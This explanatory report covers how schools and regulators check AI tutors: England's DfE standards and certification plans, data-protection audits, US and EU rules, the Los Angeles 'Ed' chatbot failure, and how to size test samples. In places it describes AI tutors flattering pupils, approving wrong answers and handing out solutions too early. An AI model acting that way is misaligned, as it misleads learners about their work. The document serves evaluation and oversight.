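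A confirmed complaint proves that a fault exists, but not how common it is. One confirmed case of a wrong helpline number is reason enough to act. For wrong feedback on fractions, a school also needs to know how often it happens, which it can estimate by having a teacher read a random sample of replies.

### Reports that help with repair

A report that says only "The AI is wrong" leaves a developer with thousands of replies to search. A pupil whose answer of 14/24 was marked wrong could help far more by including the question, her answer, the assistant's reply, the date and a note that 14/24 equals 7/12. The developer could then look up the model version, instructions and answer key in use that day, and might discover that the key accepted only 7/12.

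Liu and colleagues had most of this information, because each conversation in their collection came with the teacher's instructions and settings. This let them compare what the chatbot did with what the teacher had asked for. Karjus and colleagues could usually tell which company's chatbot a student had used, but not the exact version or settings, so nobody can trace the complaints about misreading to a particular model.

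The choice of options matters too. The scale in *The Missing Evaluation Axis* separates feedback that was "not helpful but made sense" from feedback that was "misleading or wrong". A developer would fix the first by changing how the tutor guides students and the second by correcting what it tells them, but can't tell from a thumbs-down which is needed. Teachers who tried a design for a mathematics app in *A Mixed User-Centered Approach to Enable Augmented Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) liked having ready-made options because they took little effort. But one teacher thought a button labelled "Report Error" was for bugs in the app, not for mistakes by the AI. A label such as "This feedback is wrong" would probably be clearer.

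Fixing one failure can also make another more common. Liu and colleagues added instructions to ten of the chatbots to prevent the six most common failures, then had 200 college students play the intended users of either the original or the changed version. Repetitive questioning fell from 17.8% of conversations to 2.8%, but the share in which the chatbot gave away the answer too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. After a fix, developers should therefore rerun the reported conversation several times, because replies vary, and also rerun some conversations that had gone well.

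## Standards, certificates and contracts for AI in schools

If a school finds that its new tutor answers "7/12" as soon as a pupil types in 1/3 + 1/4, the school's options depend on where, if anywhere, the supplier promised something better. The same rule, "no full solution before the pupil has tried", can appear in a standard, a certificate, a contract or a law.

| Instrument | Who checks | What follows from failure |
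|---|---|---|
| Standard | The supplier, or any customer who takes the trouble | Nothing automatic; the supplier may lose sales |
| Certificate | An assessor who follows the scheme's rules | The scheme refuses or withdraws the certificate |
| Contract term | The school, as the customer | The school can demand a repair, end the contract or claim money |
| Law | A regulator or a court | Orders, fines or compensation |

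The instruments can also support one another. A contract can oblige a supplier to meet a standard, and a law can require a certificate. In England today, the tutor that gives away the answer "7/12" breaches only a standard. Unless the contract mentions that standard, all the school can do is stop using the tutor. If the supplier sold the pupil's answers to an advertiser, data protection law would apply whatever the contract allowed.

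### England's product safety standards

England's Department for Education (DfE) published its first rules for generative AI products in January 2025. The DfE's *Generative AI* (2025) called them "expectations" and let suppliers decide how to meet them. A year later the DfE renamed them standards and added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, notes that many of the changes reflect what students asked for in a consultation, and suspects that many tools already in schools do not yet comply.

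The current version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* of 19 January 2026, has 13 headings.

| Heading | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Name the intended users and subject, and support any claims with evidence |
| Educational use cases | Choose from eight types, such as "digital assistant" or "assessment and analytics" |
| Filtering | Block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in other languages and misspellings |
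| Monitoring and reporting | Log prompts and replies, and alert staff to harmful content and safeguarding disclosures |
| Security | Resist tampering and attempts to get round the limits |
| Privacy and data protection | Explain the use of data in words a child can follow, and assess the risks |
| Intellectual property | Make no commercial use of pupils' or teachers' work without permission |
| Design and testing | Test with a realistic range of users, and test each new version before release |
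| Governance | Assess risks and run a complaints procedure |
| Cognitive development | Give hints before solutions, and report offloading |
| Emotional and social development | Limit time, and avoid human-like design |
| Mental health | Detect distress and direct the pupil to a person |
| Manipulation | Avoid flattery, pressure and unjustified confidence |

These are guidance, although several headings overlap with existing law. None sets a maximum rate of wrong feedback. The closest they come is a line under "design and testing" that a product should consistently perform as intended. A tutor that marks the correct answer 14/24 wrong could therefore still satisfy most of the list.

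The use cases also have an odd gap. Tools that mark work and give learners personalised feedback come under "assessment and analytics". The sections on filtering, monitoring, cognitive development, emotional development and mental health each name the use cases they apply to, and none names that one. The lists are not exhaustive, and a sensible supplier of essay feedback would follow the rules anyway, but others could use the omission as an excuse not to.

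### Hints, attempts and offloading

By default, a product should not provide final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with a hint or a partial step and add detail gradually. Before it explains anything, it should ask the pupil to attempt a first step, say what she understands so far, or answer a question about one part of the problem. It should show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". If the same product also has a research or writing mode that gives fuller answers, switching to that mode should involve some friction or require a teacher's approval.

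Our first pupil's 2/7 is plainly a genuine attempt, so a tutor could work up to the full solution with her. The standards don't define "genuine", so it's unclear whether typing "5" just to reach the solution would also count. Requiring an attempt first suits beginners least, because they may need a worked example before they try. The only exception the department mentions is for reviewing prior knowledge, which a beginner doesn't have. The words "by default" may mean that a teacher can switch on worked examples at the start of a new topic.

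Products should also tell teachers how often pupils ask the assistant to do the thinking for them and how much of it the assistant does. The department lists four signs of this: clicking a button to reveal a solution, pasting text into an answer box, accepting an automatic completion of more than a few words, and using an option such as "generate the full answer".

Software can easily count all four, but the counts are hard to interpret. They can make a pupil look like a cheat for pasting in a paragraph she drafted in another program, and they don't reveal when a pupil has retyped a chatbot's paragraph. Dictation software may insert its text in one block, which could make a disabled pupil appear to cheat more than anyone else in the class. A teacher can reasonably use such a report to decide whom to talk to, but it would be a poor basis for punishment.

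### Time limits, human-like design, distress and flattery

The department says every product for learners should have a default time limit. The product should first suggest a break and later end the session. Pupils should not be able to bypass the limit, but a teacher can override it by recording a reason. The department doesn't specify a number of minutes. It also tells suppliers to avoid persistent questioning that has no clear pedagogical purpose, which can easily happen with tutors trained to guide pupils.

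The rules on human-like design are unusually specific. A product should avoid phrases such as "I think" and describe its function instead, for example "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". It should have no name, avatar or character that suggests a person, except in a short, clearly marked roleplay that serves the lesson, such as practising a foreign language. MagicSchool's neutral, robotic voice for students in Bend comes much closer to this than the Raina chatbot that teachers still have. Avoiding the pronoun may not matter much, since a tutor that never says "I" can still be the only thing a lonely boy talks to in the evening. No study described so far has tested the effect of the wording by itself.

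The department lists signs of distress that a product should detect, including mentions of self-harm, references to conditions such as anxiety, a sudden rise in requests for help, spikes in use at night, and repeated refusal to end a session. The product should respond in tiers, from pointing the pupil to a support page up to alerting the school's safeguarding lead, and should always direct the pupil to human help.

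Two sections of the standards can conflict here. Under "emotional and social development", an assistant should not draw out personal disclosures. A supplier who applied that strictly might stop the assistant from asking a pupil who has mentioned hurting herself whether she is safe. This case would be worth submitting to the AIEOU group at Oxford University, which is collecting examples of products that meet the standards, clearly fail them or raise difficult questions of interpretation (AIEOU's *Call for Submissions*).

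The department classes flattery as "manipulation", along with guilt, fear, false promises of reward and claims that classmates have already finished. Its example of flattery is "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" Praising a wrong answer to a fractions question is milder, but more likely to harm the pupil's mathematics.

### Which rules a tester could measure

A tester who has access to the product and a set of scripted conversations could measure a good part of this.

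| Rule | Possible test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| No full solution before an attempt | Ask for the answer in several hundred ways and count how often it appears | Whether an attempt was genuine |
| Report offloading | Paste and click a known number of times, then compare with the report | Whether the pupil was avoiding the work |
| Enforce time limits | Run a session past the limit and try to start again | Whether the limit is the right length |
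| Avoid human-like design | Search the replies for "I" statements and claims of feeling | Whether pupils become attached anyway |
| Detect distress | Mix real signs with innocent messages, and count misses and false alarms | Whether an adult acts on the alert |
| Avoid flattery | Submit wrong work, insist that it is right, and count approvals | Where encouragement ends and flattery begins |

The standards also lack the pass marks that a test needs. They require filtering to work "effectively and reliably" and testing to be "sufficient". If a tutor gives away the solution in 3 conversations out of 100, one tester might reasonably pass it and another might reasonably fail it. Only records or interviews can confirm that the requirements on expert involvement and child-safety training have been met.

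### Watching pupils and protecting their data

A product has to record when each pupil works to detect a spike in use at night, and how often they ask for help to detect a "sudden escalation" in requests. The department also wants a report on the level and nature of every learner's engagement, including those who have given no cause for concern. But it tells suppliers to store only the minimum data necessary for monitoring and safeguarding, restrict access to authorised staff and use the data for nothing else.

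A school can in principle monitor pupils while keeping only the data that monitoring needs, but the more it wants to detect, the more data it has to keep. As a partial compromise, the department says teachers should see how much personal information a pupil shares, but not what she wrote. Her mathematics teacher would still learn that she confides in a machine, and may draw the wrong conclusion from a number with no context.

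Schools have reason to be careful about how suppliers handle children's data. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited 28 education technology (edtech) providers during 2024 and 2025 and published the results in *Edtech examined* (2026). Under data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor only follows the controller's instructions. Many providers called themselves processors for schools but also used children's information for their own purposes, according to Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection*. Nearly three quarters could not prove that this additional use was fair, according to Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*. MLex's *UK EdTech providers fall short on protecting children’s data, regulator finds* (2026) also reports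 gaps in contracts with schools, out-of-date privacy information and incomplete records of where data went.

The law firm Freeths counts 596 recommendations, or about 21 per provider, and notes that the providers agreed to be audited (Freeths' *The ICO's EdTech audit*). Companies that agree to an audit are probably no worse than those that refuse, so the wider market may well look worse. But the audits covered school databases, behaviour platforms and many kinds of classroom apps, so the results don't give a separate rate for AI tutors.

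UK law requires a written contract between a school, as data controller, and any supplier that processes personal data on its behalf. The school can use this contract to forbid the supplier from training models on pupils' work, require it to delete data when the contract ends, and insist on notice before it changes the model. A single primary school is unlikely to negotiate such terms with a company the size of Google. The Digital Futures Commission, a research project on children's lives online, therefore proposed standard clauses, written by the DfE for every school to insert in its contracts, and a certification scheme based on ten criteria.

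### The plan for certificates

The government was slow to accept certification. In a House of Lords debate in February 2026, a peer described a minister's letter from December 2025 about an accreditation service and statutory guidance (Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026)). The peer was speaking about an amendment that would have gone further, requiring a statutory code on whether edtech works and certificates for minimum standards of teaching. The government rejected the calls for statutory standards and would only "consider consulting" on a scheme for generative AI, which disappointed the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation (*UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*).

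By October, ministers were planning a certification scheme for educational technology. Kenney (2026), in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*, found few details and nothing on whether companies would have to take part. On 10 November, the Department for Education opened a consultation, *Introducing an EdTech and AI product safety certification scheme*, which closes on 4 February 2027.

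The scheme would cover many kinds of product besides chatbots. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) lists AI tutoring tools, platforms for pupils with special educational needs, and the management information systems that hold schools' records. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, adds filtering tools. The DfE would run the scheme itself. Participation would be voluntary at first but could become a legal requirement if too few suppliers joined. Certification would focus on safety, including whether suppliers had designed a product to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

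A certificate of this kind would not show whether pupils learn anything. A separate government programme, a four-year testbed with an extra £23 million, will study whether edtech reduces workload, improves outcomes and supports inclusion (Department for Education (2026)). Keeping certification separate from this research makes sense, but many busy head teachers will take a certificate to mean that the government recommends the product.

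Assessors have a reason to be lenient when the suppliers whose products they examine choose and pay them, so they need checking too, which is the purpose of accreditation. A flat assessment fee falls hardest on small companies. For example, a hypothetical fee of £10,000 adds £5 per school for a supplier with 2,000 schools and £500 per school for a supplier with 20.

When a supplier moves its tutor to a new model, scores and replies can change sharply, as the repeated marking of Brazilian essays showed. A certificate that names only the product would then describe a version pupils no longer use. The standards already call for suppliers to test new versions before release, and a certification scheme could require them to submit the results.

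### Documents or tests

Suppliers can already declare that they comply. Teachmate (2026), which sells AI tools to teachers, announced its compliance nine days after the new standards came out. Its statement describes testing by teachers, a quality check before release and periodic reviews. This may all be accurate, but nobody outside the company has to check it, and a careless company could publish the same statement. The Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Bett UK conference* names BESA (the suppliers' trade body), Microsoft and Pearson as partners in meeting the standards, but this describes an intention and doesn't show that they comply.

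The EDDS Institute, which audits edtech, argued to a parliamentary committee that existing certification schemes and procurement frameworks rely mostly on documents from the vendor, so a school can't tell whether a system is safe or only described as safe. Between September and December 2025, the institute had compared suppliers' claims about ten widely used platforms with what the systems did. It reported that companies typically demonstrated compliance through policies rather than working controls, and that several could not produce a completed data protection impact assessment, evidence of security testing or clear safeguarding controls. The institute contrasted this with medicine and aviation, where someone verifies a product before people use it.

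The submission names no platforms and usually reports "several" or "multiple" cases rather than a number, so readers can't judge how common each failure was. The institute also has a commercial interest, because EdTech Impact, a site that reviews school products, has announced a partnership with it to offer nine edtech certifications. Still, the ICO, which sells no certificates, found much the same gap between what suppliers wrote and what they did with data in its larger set of audits.

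There is still a decent case for a light scheme. Products change every few months, so a school learns little about the autumn version from a deep audit of the spring one. A heavy scheme would suit companies with compliance departments and drive out small ones, and the government's own contract notice describes AI tutoring tools as limited in number and evidence. It could also cover schools that build their own tools. One trust leader in Schools Week's *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners* finds many products too generic, and his staff use in-house tools based on the trust's own curriculum. Checking documents also has some value, because a clerk can do it in an afternoon and some of the failures that the EDDS Institute reports are missing documents.

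But paperwork can't show whether a tutor gives away answers when a student presses it or misses a sentence about self-harm, the failures that matter most in a tutor. Testing for them is also fairly cheap. Once someone has written a few thousand scripted conversations, a computer can run them overnight and again after every update. A scheme could therefore require little paperwork and still test behaviour, provided it kept some of the conversations secret so that suppliers couldn't train their tutors to pass.

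### The government's own AI tutors

The DfE is consulting on certificates while also paying for products that would need them. It wants AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils in Years 9 and 10 whose families can't afford a private tutor, and says the scheme could reach up to 450,000 of them within two years. The tools will cover English, mathematics, science and modern foreign languages (Computer Weekly's *UK government seeks collaborators for AI tutoring tools for schools*). In June 2026 eight suppliers won £360,000 each, or £2.88 million in total: Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything Education, Medly and Zero Gravity. Google, Eedi and Medly were also involved in the trials of LearnLM and of science revision described earlier. Testing in schools was to start that summer, with a national rollout by the end of 2027.

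Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* reports the objections of the Tutors' Association, which represents more than 1,500 tutors and 500 companies. The association fears that children will use the tool with no educator present, and that even a teacher in the room could not read every conversation in a full class. It asks what would happen if a child disclosed abuse. It is also uneasy that the scheme is aimed at disadvantaged pupils, and wants smaller tests before any national rollout. Its members have a financial interest in the outcome, but that does not make these concerns less valid.

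Susan Acland-Hood, the department's most senior official, told MPs that the tools would complement good classroom teaching, that the department would evaluate them carefully, and that "if it does not work, we will not do it". She also said they were meant to support pupils outside the classroom, such as by helping with homework. But the suppliers are testing their tools under teachers' supervision, so the results may not apply to homework. A teacher in the room can help when the AI tutor confuses a pupil, and may notice that she is upset, but no teacher is there when she works at home in the evening. The LearnLM trial had the same limit because it also used human supervisors.

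Opposition has grown since. In September Hiemstra (2026) shared an open letter titled *Pause the rollout of AI-mediated tutoring in England*. On 3 November the education minister Paul Waugh talked of an edtech "Wild West" and of platforms that use game-like features to increase screen time, and said the government was working on a code of practice (Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026)). Two weeks later, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported him as saying that schools should not use AI chatbots at all. Presumably he meant general chatbots, since his department is funding tutors that pupils chat with. But the product standards put "personal tutors and chatbots" in a single category, so a head teacher could understandably be unsure whether his statement covers a particular product.

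The timetable is also tight. The consultation ends less than eleven months before the end of 2027. In that time the government has to publish its response, settle the requirements, find assessors and give them time to carry out the assessments. If any of this is delayed, the tutors could reach schools across the country before anyone can certify them.

### The United States

The United States has no national equivalent of England's standards, and unions, school districts and states have acted separately. The American Federation of Teachers, one of the two big teachers' unions, drew up standards for AI in schools that Microsoft and Anthropic have adopted. The union can't fine a company that breaks them, but its members work in the classrooms where the products are used, and a public breach would be embarrassing. Both companies also help to fund the training academy for teachers that the union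 opened in 2025, so the union is setting standards for companies that give it money. Most schools buy a tutor that another company has built on one of these companies' models, and the model developer's promise doesn't by itself bind the company that writes the tutor's instructions.

School districts have more direct power, because they decide what runs on their devices and what they pay for. The two largest, New York City and Los Angeles, have restricted AI in their schools. Earlier experiences in both districts show how far this power extends. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023 and lifted the block four months later. Pupils with a phone or a computer at home could use ChatGPT throughout, so the block mostly affected pupils who had neither.

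Los Angeles instead bought a chatbot called Ed, under a contract worth up to $6 million with a start-up named AllHere. The district launched it in March 2024. Within about three months, the company had run out of money and furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the chatbot off. A former employee alleged that the system's handling of student data broke the district's own rules, and federal prosecutors later charged the founder with defrauding investors. Any right to damages under the contract was worth little because the company had no money to pay them.

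Two federal laws matter most for student data, and they penalize different parties. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets a school share records with a supplier without asking parents if the supplier does work that staff would otherwise do, handles the records under the school's direct control and uses them only for that work. Its main penalty, the loss of federal funding, falls on the school rather than the supplier. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which covers children under 13, the Federal Trade Commission can fine the company. Some states add their own rules. New York bars suppliers from selling student data and prescribes contract terms, and California bars them from using the data for targeted advertising.

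Many Californian teachers don't think that is enough. *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026), a guest commentary in CalMatters, calls for a moratorium until teachers have had training and the state has stronger privacy protections. A pause would prevent some harm, but it would also stop the supervised trials that could show which products help, unless the state exempted those trials.

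### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the only one of these instruments that puts legal duties on suppliers specifically because their AI is for education. It classes four educational uses as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer what the student does next
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
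- monitoring students for cheating during tests

A tutor that estimates a pupil's skill and uses the estimate to choose her next exercise very probably comes under the second. It is harder to say whether a tool that only suggests improvements to a draft does too. The Act exempts systems that do a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished, unless they profile individuals, and a running estimate of one child's weaknesses looks a lot like a profile.

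Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, give clear instructions, allow for human oversight, and make the system appropriately accurate and secure. Schools that use such a system must follow the instructions and put a competent person in charge of oversight. Public schools must also assess the system's effect on people's rights before they start using it. Fines for suppliers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

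Critics of document-based certificates could raise similar objections to the Act, which lets suppliers carry out their own conformity assessments for educational uses. But a false declaration under the Act has legal consequences, and a regulator can demand the evidence, neither of which applies to Teachmate's declaration.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it would apply to a voice tutor that judged from a child's tone that she was bored. It probably doesn't apply to a program that looks for distress in typed messages, as England's standards require.

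The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as education. A school in Dublin that buys an AI tutor this winter can ask for the risk assessment and accuracy figures, but until the duties apply it will need a contract term to be sure of getting them.

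## Checks a school or university can make before students use an assistant

A head teacher who wants a fractions tutor for this winter's homework can't wait for England's certification scheme or the EU's postponed duties. She has to rely on the supplier's answers, other people's evaluations and whatever her staff have time to test. The most routine checks are of the supplier's paperwork, where a school can learn a lot about data protection but very little about tutoring.

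### Questionnaires and assessments

Many American universities send suppliers the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, a long spreadsheet of questions about security and privacy that has also covered AI since 2025. In the UK and the EU, a school or university must write a data protection impact assessment if a product is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In it, staff set out what data the product collects and why, what could go wrong, and how they will reduce the risk. Both checks are hard to complete if the supplier doesn't know where it stores pupils' work.

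Some products reach students with hardly any check. San Diego's school board approved an AI grading tool as part of a broader contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin, in a unanimous vote that also covered more than 70 other items. Nobody on the board seems to have known about the tool, according to The Markup (2024). This became public after a teacher told reporters that the tool saved her time but sometimes gave students the wrong grade. Suppliers are also adding AI features to established courses, according to EdReports (2026), a nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, so a product that a school vetted years ago may have become a feedback assistant since.

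Hillman, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *AIED and EdTech Procurement*, heard similar stories at a discussion with staff from British schools, colleges and universities. Ten schools in one group had bought similar products without knowing it, and the group then built a shared dashboard of what each school used. A university buyer complained that even routine purchases took a very long time, while a colleague from another part of the sector described a "Wild West" of tools that teachers can sign up for without oversight. The participants chose to attend, and Hillman founded the EDDS audit business, so these accounts don't show how common the problems are. Still, a school needs to know which products it has before it can test them, and listing everything that writes replies to students takes almost no effort.

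### How Los Angeles lost "Ed"

Ed, the chatbot that Los Angeles bought from AllHere, mainly answered students' and parents' questions about grades, tests and school buses. The district invited bids in February 2023 and tried the chatbot with about 1,000 students. After the launch in March 2024, it gave another 55,000 students access and planned to include everyone by the start of the next school year, according to Education Week (2024).

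Ed was withdrawn that June after most of AllHere's staff had left and nobody remained to supervise it, LAist reports. The quality of its answers had little to do with the withdrawal. The district said it had known of no red flags about the company's finances. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* that the founder told investors in 2021 that AllHere had earned about $3.7 million the year before, when it had earned about $11,000. She also allegedly named New York City's education department as a customer, although AllHere had no contract with it. These accusations concern what she told investors. If she made the same claims to Los Angeles, a phone call to New York would have shown that the one about the education department was false.

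The other problem was the handling of students' data. Chris Whiteley, a former senior director of software engineering at AllHere, alleged that Ed put students' personal information into every request to the AI model, even when the question didn't require it, and that seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad. Keierleber (2024), in *Whistleblower*, quotes him as saying that the product worked, "but it worked by cheating". The contract barred AllHere from storing student data outside the United States without the district's written consent, so AllHere would presumably have given a reassuring answer on a questionnaire.

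Someone testing Ed's replies would have seen correct grades but not where the data had been sent. One possible clue was that Ed could answer a plain "Hello" with the student's grades and progress towards graduation. To trace the data, an engineer would have had to create a test account for a fictional student and inspect what the software sent out.

AllHere went bankrupt. In February 2026 the FBI searched the home of Alberto Carvalho, the superintendent who had championed Ed, and he resigned in June. AP's *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026) reports that the investigation appears to concern the AllHere contract, though the authorities have given no details. Carvalho denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reviewed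 the case in June.

Besides testing the assistant's replies, a school should ask the supplier for audited accounts and call several of its existing customers. It should also plan how it will get its data back and what pupils will do for homework if the supplier closes. Education Week quotes Jeremy Roschelle of the nonprofit Digital Promise, who estimated in 2024 that only about a third of the new companies selling AI products to schools would still exist a year later. A large supplier is less likely to close, but it usually charges more and gives less attention to what one district needs.

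### What pilots have measured

Education Week contrasts Ed with Jill Watson, a chatbot that Ashok Goel and his team have been developing for adult learners at Georgia Tech since 2016. Eight years later, it had worked in only 60 or 70 of the university's roughly 3,000 classes, and the team was still using teachers' comments to improve it. Such comments can show that a reply confused students or contradicted the course, but to find out whether students learned more, the university would have to compare similar classes with and without the chatbot.

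LMU Munich's mock statistics exam is a better model for checking accuracy, because a lecturer read every reply and a wrong reply could not lower anyone's grade. It did not measure what students could do on their own afterwards.

Sparks (2025), in *Want Teachers to Learn How to Use AI for Instruction?*, describes how more than 80 teachers and administrators from 18 schools in California designed and piloted their own AI tools. One lesson was that they needed a clear idea of the classroom problem as well as technical training. Researchers spent a second year with the project for the Center on Reinventing Public Education's *Putting AI Into Practice* (2026), analysing pilot data, observing meetings and interviewing leaders. People who have built a tool can explain well why it was awkward to use in class, but they are not the best judges of whether it worked.

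A large study with a comparison group can answer that question. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) describes one such study of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice site Khan Academy. Students with access to Khanmigo did no better in mathematics than students who only practised on the site. If many of them ignored the tutor, as the headline suggests, the result doesn't show how it affects a pupil who answers its questions. A school deciding whether to pay for access should still take the average result seriously, because its own pupils will be just as free to ignore the tutor.

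### Reviews by outsiders

Few products have such a study to support them. Apfel reports in *Study*, a September 2026 EdSurge article, that only one of the ten suppliers EdReports examined had third-party evidence that its AI features improved results. Apfel also says that updates schools never see make it hard for them to be sure a product still works.

That same month, Schwartz (2026) wrote in Education Week about a project that had found some AI learning tools promising and warned that others could hurt achievement. The project was probably Instruction Partners' *AI in Action Learning Tour*, which covered 20 products that students use directly, including Khanmigo, MagicSchool and ChatGPT. For each product, the reviewers talked to the company and to educators who used it, then watched students work with it. They visited 16 school systems in seven American states and interviewed more than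 50 teachers and 100 students.

Each product's profile covers what the AI, the teacher and the students do, what users think, and what evidence of learning exists. The profiles are very useful for a school drawing up a shortlist, but the reviewers made only 32 classroom observations, fewer than two per product. An observer can see that a tutor gives too much away, or that half the class has stopped reading its hints, but is unlikely to see a fault that occurs in one conversation in a hundred. Instruction Partners plans to study at least 20 more products this school year and to work with a research institution on evidence of whether the products improve learning.

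Common Sense Media also publishes risk assessments of AI products. Its testers use a product as a child or teacher would, then rate the risk on a scale that runs up to "unacceptable". In 2025 it rated AI assistants for teachers a moderate risk. In one test, its staff asked for behaviour plans for imaginary pupils and changed only the names. The plans for names common among Black pupils differed from those for names common among white pupils, which a teacher reading a single plan could not have noticed. A rating like this can alert a school to a danger it hadn't considered, but it doesn't measure how often a product makes mistakes. A tutor rated "moderate" may therefore handle fractions very well or very badly.

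England's testbed is meant to produce stronger evidence. The Department for Education's *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed* (2025) describes a testbed as a lasting arrangement between schools, researchers and developers, within which many separate studies can run. It sets out four ways to organise one:

- In co-design, teachers and developers work together on a product at an early stage.
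- "Test and learn" means short classroom trials, after which the developer improves the product.
- An evidence hub runs or gathers rigorous studies, including randomised trials, and publishes the results.
- A network lets schools and developers share experience.

An evidence hub would be the most useful source for a head teacher choosing a tutor, but its studies are expensive and slow. Short trials are quicker, though they may not meet the standard for showing that a product works. Leanlab Education, an American testbed, spends three or four weeks testing whether people can use a tool, and 8 to 12 weeks on trials in which the developer changes the tool between rounds. GovTech reports that Leanlab presented six classroom studies of five AI tools at a webinar where the speakers didn't name the tools. Withholding the names probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it means schools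 can't use the results to decide which tool to buy. AIR's *Key Insights From a Scan of AI Tools for K-12 Teachers* (2026), which covers tools that teachers use themselves, is part of another American project to build benchmarks and a testbed.

### Building a test for one tutor

Before testing a tutor, staff should write down how pupils will use it, for example: "Year 7 pupils will practise adding fractions at home, after a lesson on common denominators, with no adult present." For this use, staff can skip essays but need to test how the tutor responds when a pupil writes something worrying at nine in the evening. They also have to decide whether to accept 14/24 or require an answer in lowest terms.

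The test cases should come from real exercise books, with the names removed. If pupils will photograph their working, the testers should submit photographs too, because a typed copy hides any trouble the tutor has with handwriting. Randomly chosen homework will contain mostly standard solutions, so teachers need to add plenty of wrong answers and valid but unusual ones, which the models in the propositional logic study judged least accurately. They should also add a few right answers with faulty reasoning. Some conversations should continue after the first reply, with a tester playing a pupil who demands the answer or insists that 2/7 is right.

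Two teachers then judge each piece of work before they see the tutor's reply, so that it can't sway them. Afterwards they separately check whether anything in the reply is false, whether its assessment of the work is correct, and whether it gives away the solution before the pupil has tried. When the teachers disagree, they should discuss the case and set it aside if it remains a matter of taste. A single mark out of ten for "quality" would be quicker, but it wouldn't show what had gone wrong.

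The school should set a separate limit on the rate of each kind of failure before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the tutor achieves. The limits below are invented. The last column shows how many suitable cases the tutor must get through without a failure before the school can be 95% confident that the failure rate is within the limit.

| Failure | Highest acceptable rate | Cases needed, with no failures |
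|---|---|---|
| Gives the solution before the pupil has tried | 5% | 59 |
| Rejects a valid but unusual answer | 5% | 59 |
| Approves a wrong answer | 2% | 149 |
| Misses a clear sign that a pupil is at risk | 1% | 299 |
| Produces sexual or violent content | 0.1% | 2,995 |

### How many conversations are enough

If a tutor fails in a proportion p of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is

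(1 − p)ⁿ

A school that sees no failures in 300 test conversations can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The rate could still be just under 1%, which would mean nearly 1,000 failures if pupils across a group of schools have 100,000 conversations in a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the testers need about 3,000 conversations without a failure, and even then there could be up to 100 failures in the 100,000.

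One failure in 300 raises the highest plausible rate to about 1.6%, and five raise it to about 3.5%. A tutor whose true failure rate is 0.5% meets a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 conversations without a failure. To avoid rejecting good tutors because of bad luck, a school has to test more cases and allow a few failures. For a 5% limit, for example, it could run 124 cases and accept up to two failures.

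Only conversations in which a failure could have happened count towards these totals. If 60 of the 300 conversations contain wrong work and the tutor approves none of it, it could still approve almost 5% of wrong work in general. Ten sums submitted 30 times each also test less than 300 different sums. In Munich, many of the errors came from just two tasks, so a tester who only repeated the other tasks would have missed them. Repeats are useful for seeing how much replies vary, but testing how the tutor copes with new work requires different examples.

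### A pilot, then monitoring

If a tutor passes the earlier checks, a school can try it in a few classes with a teacher in the room, then test the pupils without it. Comparing one class of 30 that uses the tutor with another that does ordinary homework would, by the usual calculation, reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. It would almost certainly miss a harm the size of the one from the plain chatbot in Turkey, which was 0.19 standard deviations.

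The school can detect smaller effects if both classes take turns using the tutor. One class uses it for fractions and does ordinary homework for angles, the other does the reverse, and everyone takes both tests alone. The school can then compare each pupil's score with the tutor to her own score without it. If pupils' scores on the two topics correlate at 0.7, a test with the same 60 pupils can detect an effect of about 0.28 standard deviations. The topics must not build on each other, or what a pupil learned with the tutor will carry over into the second test. Even this design could miss the Turkish effect, so schools that use the same tutor should pool their results. A second test a few weeks later would show how much pupils remember.

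Once the tutor is in general use, a teacher should read a random sample of conversations every month, as well as any that pupils complain about. When the supplier changes the model, the school needs to run the original test again and compare the results case by case. If both versions fail 12 of the 300 cases but only four of those cases are the same, the update has fixed eight failures and introduced eight others, even though the failure rate is unchanged.

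### What a small school can afford

If two teachers spend three minutes each on every conversation, 300 conversations take 30 hours of their time, and 3,000 take 300 hours. A village primary school with four teachers won't spend that long. But one teacher could mark 60 conversations in an afternoon, and if none of them shows a failure, that rules out failure rates above about 5%. This is enough to catch a tutor that often approves wrong sums or gives the answer on request.

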